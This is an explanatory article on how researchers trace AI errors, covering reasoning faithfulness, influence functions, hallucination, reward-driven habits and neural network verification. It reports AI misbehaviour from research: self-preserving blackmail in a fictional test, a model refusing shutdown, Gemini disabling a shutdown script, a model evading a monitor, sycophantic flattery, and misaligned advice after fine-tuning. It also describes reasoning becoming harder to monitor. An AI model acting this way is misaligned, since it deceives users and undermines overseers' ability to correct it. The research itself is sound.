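Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on training method than on model size. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of their final answers did. A user who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence recorded in the reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly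 more often than other models do.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The total of 41,832 runs also implies that each model answered each question only once without a hint and once with each type of hint. Some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint, such as rounding in a near-tie. Counting those changes as undisclosed use of hints would make the reasoning look less complete than it was.

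Researchers can draw a hypothesis to test from a model's stated reasoning even if it is incomplete, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script.

### Did a written step affect the answer?

Each token of a model's written reasoning becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a written step can affect the answer even if the reasoning omits other causes. Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

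Resampling is a less artificial test. The investigator cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence and has the model continue many times, then compares the answers with those from runs that keep the sentence. If 60 of 100 answers are wrong with the sentence and 20 of 100 are wrong when the model writes something different there, the sentence raised the error rate by 40 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied this method to two small reasoning models. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations. A wrong answer may therefore result more from an early choice of approach than from the arithmetic that follows.

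When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled the reasoning until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. They studied a fictional scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect, equivalent to moving a 50 percent chance of blackmail by about two to four percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

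Macar and colleagues interpreted the sentences about survival as rationalisations rather than causes. That is reasonable for the sentences themselves, but deleting a sentence doesn't remove whatever in the activations led the model to write it, and that could still affect the outcome.

They also used resampling to study hints that don't appear in the model's reasoning. They ran a 14-billion-parameter model 100 times on each question, with and without a professor's wrong suggestion, and kept 40 questions where the suggestion raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the suggested answer but didn't mention the professor. They pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the suggestion and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model reached the professor's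 answer, and this rate usually rose without a sudden jump.

They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices. The gradual rise is weak evidence for this on its own, because reasoning that ended in a particular answer would tend to lead there again even if no hint had influenced it. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint, and this is stronger evidence. If this account is right, each sentence may look sensible and affect the answer without the reader being able to see why the model chose it.

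### Models that write less down

These methods depend on written reasoning, and the newest models provide less of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests of how well a second model could infer facts about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. When given only the reasoning, the second model generally did worse than it had with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and that Astra seemed to have less need for written reasoning.

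Most, but not all, of the gap closed when Astra wrote at greater length. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers to those questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's final answers did. An investigator should therefore read both the reasoning and the final answer.

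Astra can also write reasoning that has nothing to do with its task. OpenAI asked it which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. This shows that the model could answer without writing down how it reached the answer. Because it was following an instruction, the example isn't evidence that it hides its reasoning on its own initiative.

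OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to general progress. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token. OpenAI expects a model's written reasoning to become less informative as models improve, though it calls its measures imperfect.

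Researchers outside the company see the same trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening in its tests of unreleased systems. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* proposes tracking unwritten reasoning by estimating how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that all leading companies should publish how this estimate changes as their models become better at predicting text.

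### When self-reports are right

Models sometimes describe themselves accurately. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Researchers can check these predictions by scoring the answers. To check a report about an internal state, they need independent evidence of that state, which they have if, for instance, they created it themselves.

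Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that models can report on some of their internal states. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the J-lens, later found that Claude can report on a small set of its representations, while much more of its processing happens automatically. This finding would fit the addition example, in which Haiku gave the right sum but described its method incorrectly. It also suggests that a model's account of an error will be more reliable in some parts than in others, and the account alone may not show which.

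Training can make a model's written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, meaning that reading the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model answers A or B equally often, reasoning that reveals the answer removes one bit of uncertainty. The method needs no labelled examples and avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things.

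The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to compress its reasoning and one that had learned to evade a monitor. It helped with all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

But a model's reasoning can predict its answer without revealing what caused it. If a chain of thought ends with "so the answer is B", a reader knows what the answer will be, even if the reasoning doesn't mention that the teacher suggested B. Researchers could test whether the training also helps to explain errors by repeating the hint experiments before and after it and comparing how often the model mentions a hint that changed its answer.

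## Can a mistake be traced back to training?

Prompts, activations and written reasoning can show how a finished model produced an error. The model's weights come from training, so we can also ask whether it would have made the same error if some of the training examples, or the answers that training rewarded, had been different. This was easy to answer for the husky classifier because the researchers had picked its twenty training photographs. It is harder for a language model, which learns from far more text than anyone could read.

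### Leaving out one example

The most direct test is to delete one training example, train the model again from the start, and compare the two models on the case that went wrong:

leave-one-out effect = test loss without the example − test loss with it

If the loss on the correct answer falls when the example is gone, the example was contributing to the error.

Retraining the model without each example in turn would take as many runs as there are examples, and one run of a large model is already very expensive. Comparing just two runs is also unreliable, because training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the examples. Two runs on identical data therefore produce different models, and this difference can easily hide the effect of one example. To measure the effect of just 50 examples on GPT-2 Small, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds (starting points for the random choices).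 Each seed required one run with all the data and 50 runs with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs.

The test also misses causes when either one would be enough on its own. If two websites repeat the same false claim and the model can learn it from either, it will still learn the claim after one is deleted. The same problem came up with the snow and the forest in the husky example.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

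An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. For N training examples, the estimate is:

change in test loss if example m is removed ≈ (1/N) × g(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(m)

- g(m) is the gradient of the training loss. It gives, for every weight, how fast the loss on example m would change if that weight increased, and so how hard the example pulls on the weight.
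- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix, or Hessian. H measures how sharply the average training loss bends as the weights change. Where it bends sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one example moves them very little.
- g(test) is the gradient of the test loss, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in the error. (The ᵀ just lines up the numbers for multiplication.)

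Suppose a model predicts taxi fares with a single weight, the price per kilometre. It learned a weight of 3 from 100 rides, using half the squared error as its loss. One ride was 2 kilometres long and cost 12 because of heavy traffic, but the model predicts 6. The gradient for this ride is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12. The curvature of the loss is the average squared distance of the 100 rides, say 4. A new ride of 1 kilometre costs 2, but the model predicts 3, so the test gradient is 1 × (3 − 2) = 1.

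estimated change = (1/100) × 1 × (1/4) × (−12) = −0.03

Refitting the model without the expensive ride lowers the test loss by 0.02984, so the estimate is almost exact. The ride contributed only a little to the error, since the loss is still about 0.47 without it.

The estimate works so well here because there is one best weight and the fitting procedure found it. But many different settings of a neural network's weights can fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. For a model with a billion weights, the curvature matrix also has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

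### Which passages influence a language model?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to language models at large scale, with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. The researchers treated each layer separately and built its part of the curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices.

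In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, writing that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". The researchers looked for training passages that made this answer more likely. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "existing" in a text about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

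Grosse and colleagues concluded that models give such answers by imitating similar behaviour in their training text rather than through sophisticated planning. That is plausible, but they analysed smaller models than the one that wrote the answer, and analysed them only before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Their results are therefore much better evidence of how the assistant became able to give that answer than of why it gave it.

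They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so there may be no single passage responsible for an ordinary answer. An influence of 1 means adding another copy of a passage would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight cases they plotted, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. The top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the case.

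### Do the estimates match retraining?

Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the finished model close to its existing weights, rather than with the effect of retraining, and they acknowledged that influence functions match retraining poorly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether training had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

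Some checks take less computation than removing examples one at a time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a check that retrains models on random subsets of the data and tests whether the estimates predict their outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mainly uses a proxy that avoids full retraining by measuring how much the top-ranked examples add to the probability of an output. It then tests the proxy by retraining without those examples.

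*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a November study, tested whether the top-ranked passages contain what the model needed to learn. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, then trained a second model on the rest. Where the first model succeeded and the second failed, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for the first model.

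For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten passages had the right pattern, but for facts it was at most 35 percent. In one analysis of a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top passages for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. A keyword search found sentences with words like "himself" perfectly, while the best influence method reached only 30 percent. Many of the other passages were still relevant, though. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

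Retraining the Wikipedia model without the sentences behind the facts lowered its accuracy on them by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. By these figures, the original model had learned about 660 facts. The retrained model failed on 261 of them but got roughly 160 others right that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing the sentences also removed support for some wrong answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for instance, the model could correctly answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. If so, the original model's mistake about Prague came partly from true sentences about Poland. However, they trained each model with only one seed and shuffled the two datasets differently, so chance may account for some of the changes.

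*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to find training data that affects a direction inside the model, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, instead of the model's output on one test example. This may be more useful for explaining a recurring kind of error than a single wrong answer.

### Why models invent rare facts

Some errors result from the goal of training itself, so no list of influential passages would fully explain them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model trained to match its data will invent some facts even if every sentence in the data is true. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

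The argument starts by using the model as a classifier of true and false statements. Anything to which the model gives more than a certain probability counts as true. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are random falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − (true statements / false statements) − δ

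The classifier can fail by giving a falsehood too much probability, in which case the model will sometimes write it. It can also give a true statement too little, and if there are many more falsehoods than truths, most of the missing probability goes to falsehoods. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as true and how often they really occur. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small.

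Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing's method for estimating unseen cases implies that about 20 percent of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that matches its data will give dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the model to invent at least about 20 percent of birthdays. By the same argument, it should make few errors about the capitals of countries, since they all appear many times.

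The word "about" matters here. The exact bound for N training examples, which holds with 99 percent probability, is:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the proved minimum is about 19 percent for a billion examples and about 8 percent for a million.

The bound applies only to base models, which have had no further training. A program could avoid inventing facts by answering from a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say that models still invent facts after later training partly because most tests give no credit for that reply. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers simply as right or wrong. Under that marking, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the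 same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so declining is better.

In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so the models would score worse on an ordinary test. When the question stated how much credit a model would get for declining, the models scored better with the remedy. The experiment shows that common scoring can discourage a useful fix. It doesn't measure how many invented facts in current models are due to such scoring. Measuring that would require training models under different rules.

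The theory also doesn't predict which fact a model will invent. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the real one is in autumn). The theory explains why a wrong date was likely, but not why the model gave these three. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed a paper to Karpathy but not to Batson. That difference depends on the features that suppress the model's default refusal. Other mistakes have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word as four tokens instead of eight letters.

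### Habits that came from a reward

After learning to predict text, models go through reinforcement learning, in which developers score their answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These scores, or rewards, can encourage behaviour nobody wanted. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In what OpenAI called an "early assessment", its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but this reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered.

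OpenAI had better evidence about why its models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin", almost 80 times as many per response as the rest.

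OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks that later training on the models' own answers reinforced the habit. It found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

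This account is convincing, but OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. A simple check would be to replace only the word "goblin" in those answers and score them again.

Evidence from inside a model can also lead investigators to faulty data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a second model to describe Claude's activations in words. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that someone had translated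 training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data. Because the descriptions often contain false details, this discovery is much better evidence than the descriptions alone, but it doesn't show that removing the data would have prevented the error.

### From bad car advice to robbing a bank

Researchers can determine whether a mistake came from training when the training set is small enough to change and train on again. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank. Training on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects also produced broad misbehaviour, but training on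 correct answers in the same subjects did not.

The researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features inside the model before and after the extra training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and tested whether strengthening each one caused misbehaviour. The one that did so most effectively was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

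Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. The extra training rewarded bad car advice, and strengthening the persona made that advice more likely, but it also produced the character's other behaviour. The feature is only part of the explanation, because strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which other features could produce.

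*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses another possible objection, that the feature only describes a model that has already gone wrong. It identifies persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misbehaviour in up to 62 percent of answers. They then searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Nobody has shown that a model trained without such stories would lack the features.

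The evidence that the narrow training set caused the misbehaviour is stronger than OpenAI's evidence about goblins or flattery. Wang and colleagues changed the training data, included matching sets of correct answers, repeated the training with three random seeds, and directly changed the proposed mechanism. But they wrote the harmful data for the experiment and already knew what misbehaviour to look for. OpenAI had to explain habits that emerged from many overlapping changes to a product, which is closer to the problem investigators face when an AI agent misbehaves.

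When good and bad data were mixed, the model began to misbehave once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, while for code it took three-quarters. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5 percent bad data, before any misbehaviour showed up in the tests. The feature could therefore give early warning that a training set is harming the model, though it wouldn't identify which of the 6,000 examples were responsible.

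## Can an explanation be turned into a guarantee?

Developers mostly learn how often a model fails by testing it. Suppose they pick 10,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the model gets every one right. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives a simple rule:

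highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developers would need three million prompts without a failure.

The rule also holds only for prompts chosen in the same way as the tested ones. If users start asking for different things, or someone searches for prompts that make the model fail, the 10,000 successes no longer support the bound. A proof could cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

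### Passing ranges through a network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a whole region of inputs, such as every image that can be made by changing each pixel of a given photograph by at most a small amount. There are too many such images to run each one through the network, so the verifier starts with the range of each input number and calculates a range that must contain each activation in the first layer, then in the second, and so on to the logits. If the range for the "husky" logit minus the "wolf" logit is entirely above zero, the network outputs "husky" for every image in the region.

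These ranges are safe but often much too wide. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x is between −1 and 1. The result is always 0. But a verifier that treats the two terms separately calculates that each is between 0 and 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for their difference. That range allows for the first term being 0 while the second is 1, which can't happen. In a deep network, this excess width can build up from layer to layer until the final range is useless.

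Knowing that the two terms are equal removes the slack. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes zonotopes, which can record this kind of fact. The verifier writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, and different quantities can share an unknown. If it writes both terms as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a shared unknown, their difference is exactly 0 for any value of e.

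The verifier can also split the problem into cases. When x is negative, both terms are 0, and when x is positive, both equal x, so the difference is 0 either way. But 30 neurons that could each be on or off may need 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. One fact about how the network works can make this search unnecessary, so some researchers hope that reverse engineering will make proofs shorter.

### What verifiers can prove

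No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast solution.

In one such puzzle, you have to set each switch (A, B, C and so on) to 0 or 1 so that every condition on a list holds. The condition "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 for that setting and 0 for all the others. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. (Extra neurons can rule out switch values between 0 and 1.) Anyone who could quickly tell whether the sum can reach 0 could therefore quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

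That result is about the worst case, and verifiers often do well on networks that people want to use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what this year's tools had to prove or disprove. Some of the tasks were:

| Network | Parameters | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice in stated flight situations |
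| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to one pixel, several pixels or the whole image |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every input number |
| safeNLP, two sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a box around a sentence and its rewordings |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 statements in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. A counterexample is useful in itself because it is a specific input on which the network breaks the rule.

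The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), α,β-CROWN proved some statements about VGGNet16 in under eight seconds each. Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the team that supplied them also replaced one of the usual rescaling steps with a simpler one. None of the competition's networks generates text.

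Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verification can still fail. Ladner and colleagues report that the verification tool α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers unanswered, even with 1,000 seconds for each question. One classifier labelled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label would stay correct after small changes for only 66.0 percent of all test images. For some of the remaining images, a small change does make the label wrong, and for others the tool ran out of time.

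Verifiers can also be wrong. An unfinished tool called Agate gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers ignore rounding, so on a near-tie a network may break a rule proved for its idealised version. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Shortening a proof with an explanation

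Most verifiers don't use an explanation of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation would help. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

The models use a simple method. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, the 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 39, and the 12 and the 7 get almost none, so the model outputs 40.

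The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. The longest runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to the input would mean running 64 times as many sequences.

A second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a sequence contains several different small numbers, their combined effect can't be worse than the effect of the worst one repeated. The proof therefore has to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The remaining 100 strategies use more of the explanation, for instance that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. These are the average results for some of them:

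| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for a shared number | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter but loses another 25 points.

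The drop in the last row has the same cause as the slack in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Suppose one part of a score is either 0 or 10, depending on a number in the sequence, and a second part is about 10 minus the first. The total is always about 10, but a proof that adds the lowest value of each part can guarantee only about 0. Gross and colleagues moved the predictable portion of the second part into the first before taking the lowest values, which doubled the accuracy they could prove.

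The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. An ablation experiment might replace an unexplained activation with its average, but the proof must allow for the value that would lower accuracy the most. A wrong explanation therefore produces a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0 percent accurate", but never a false one.

This makes proofs a way to grade explanations as well as networks, a use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. Wu and colleagues used them this way to compare two accounts of the networks that combine rearrangements. In the models that find the largest number, the bounds were generally tighter when the attention step was closer to the simple rule the proof assumed, although there was a lot of scatter.

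### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A proof can also be about an explanation rather than accuracy. Researchers usually test only sample inputs to check that a circuit behaves like the whole network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used α,β-CROWN to check this for whole regions of inputs.

The researchers combined the network and the circuit into one larger network that fed both the same input. They then used the verifier to try to prove that, for every image in a small region, the two sets of logits never differed by more than a fixed amount. Starting from the full network, they removed one part at a time and kept each removal only if the proof still worked. For comparison, they built other circuits the same way but checked them only on sample images.

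| Task | Sample-checked circuits that matched throughout the region | Average parts, sample-checked | Average parts, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

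All the proved circuits match throughout the region, because the method rejects any that don't. A circuit that passed on the samples often failed on nearly identical images. Surprisingly, adding one to three parts was usually enough to fix this. However, the sample-checked circuits took less than a second to find, and the networks were small.

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the parts outside it, so Hadad and colleagues also required the circuit to work for every combination of values those parts could take across the region. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages met this requirement, depending on the task.

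A circuit proved to match a network's output may not show how the network works. In one of the paper's examples, six parts each compute something from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂. One part that computes x₂ is enough to reproduce the output, but so is a pair of parts that compute x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", since combining them cancels x₁. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and have no unnecessary parts. Two explanations can therefore attribute the same error to different parts, even when both are proved to match the network's output.

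Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. The problem remains intractable if the network has only a few layers, or if the goal is only a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

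Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons in a fixed order. Keeping all 1,000 reproduces the output and keeping none doesn't, so at some point adding one more neuron must restore the output. A researcher can find such a neuron in about ten tests by keeping the first 500, then the first 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. The resulting circuit may contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, but it stops reproducing the output if that neuron is removed. That neuron is a decent place to start investigating an error, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding it doesn't take a large amount of computation.

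### When small errors add up

In the short proofs about the largest of four numbers, the rule for attention comes from multiplying several grids of weights together. In the combined grid, the simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so ignoring the rest adds little error. But multiplying the grids takes computation. When Gross and colleagues tried to reduce it by simplifying each grid first, they had to assume that the small leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless. This problem could be much worse in bigger networks.

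For example, 1,000 leftovers of size 0.01 could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.3. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why such leftovers cancel, and in those cases no short proof can rely on the cancellation. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, focuses its research on such estimates and wants to calculate them from the weights, as it tried to do for the AlgZoo networks. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could be valuable. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to measure it, but someone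 who knew the three conditions could test each one separately with about three million inputs in total.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some method can meet the AlgZoo standard of doing at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. If a network fails on 1 percent of inputs, 10,000 random samples typically give the failure rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, so the method would have to be at least that accurate in the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times. ARC tests the method on a question picked at random from a large set, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer.

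The method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. ARC illustrates it with a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0 but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would count the 1s on those 100 inputs but still estimate an average of 0 for the rest, because there is no known reason to expect them to be similar.

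In this approach, no person needs to understand the explanation. It could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided a program can use it. This could make the approach easier to scale than ordinary interpretability, but people might learn how often a model fails without learning why.

### A result for random networks

In 2026, ARC reported that it could beat sampling on one kind of network, untrained networks with wide layers and random weights. The method passes an approximate description of all possible activations through the network, without running it on any input. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average activation after ReLU is about 0.4. If the output is three times this neuron minus twice another like it, the average output is about 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. ARC's full method also tracks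 how activations vary together and how they depart from bell curves.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests an estimation method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer because ARC hadn't optimised the code. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 10,000 samples require, it could sometimes estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 30 percent. 10,000 random samples would almost certainly have included no such event.

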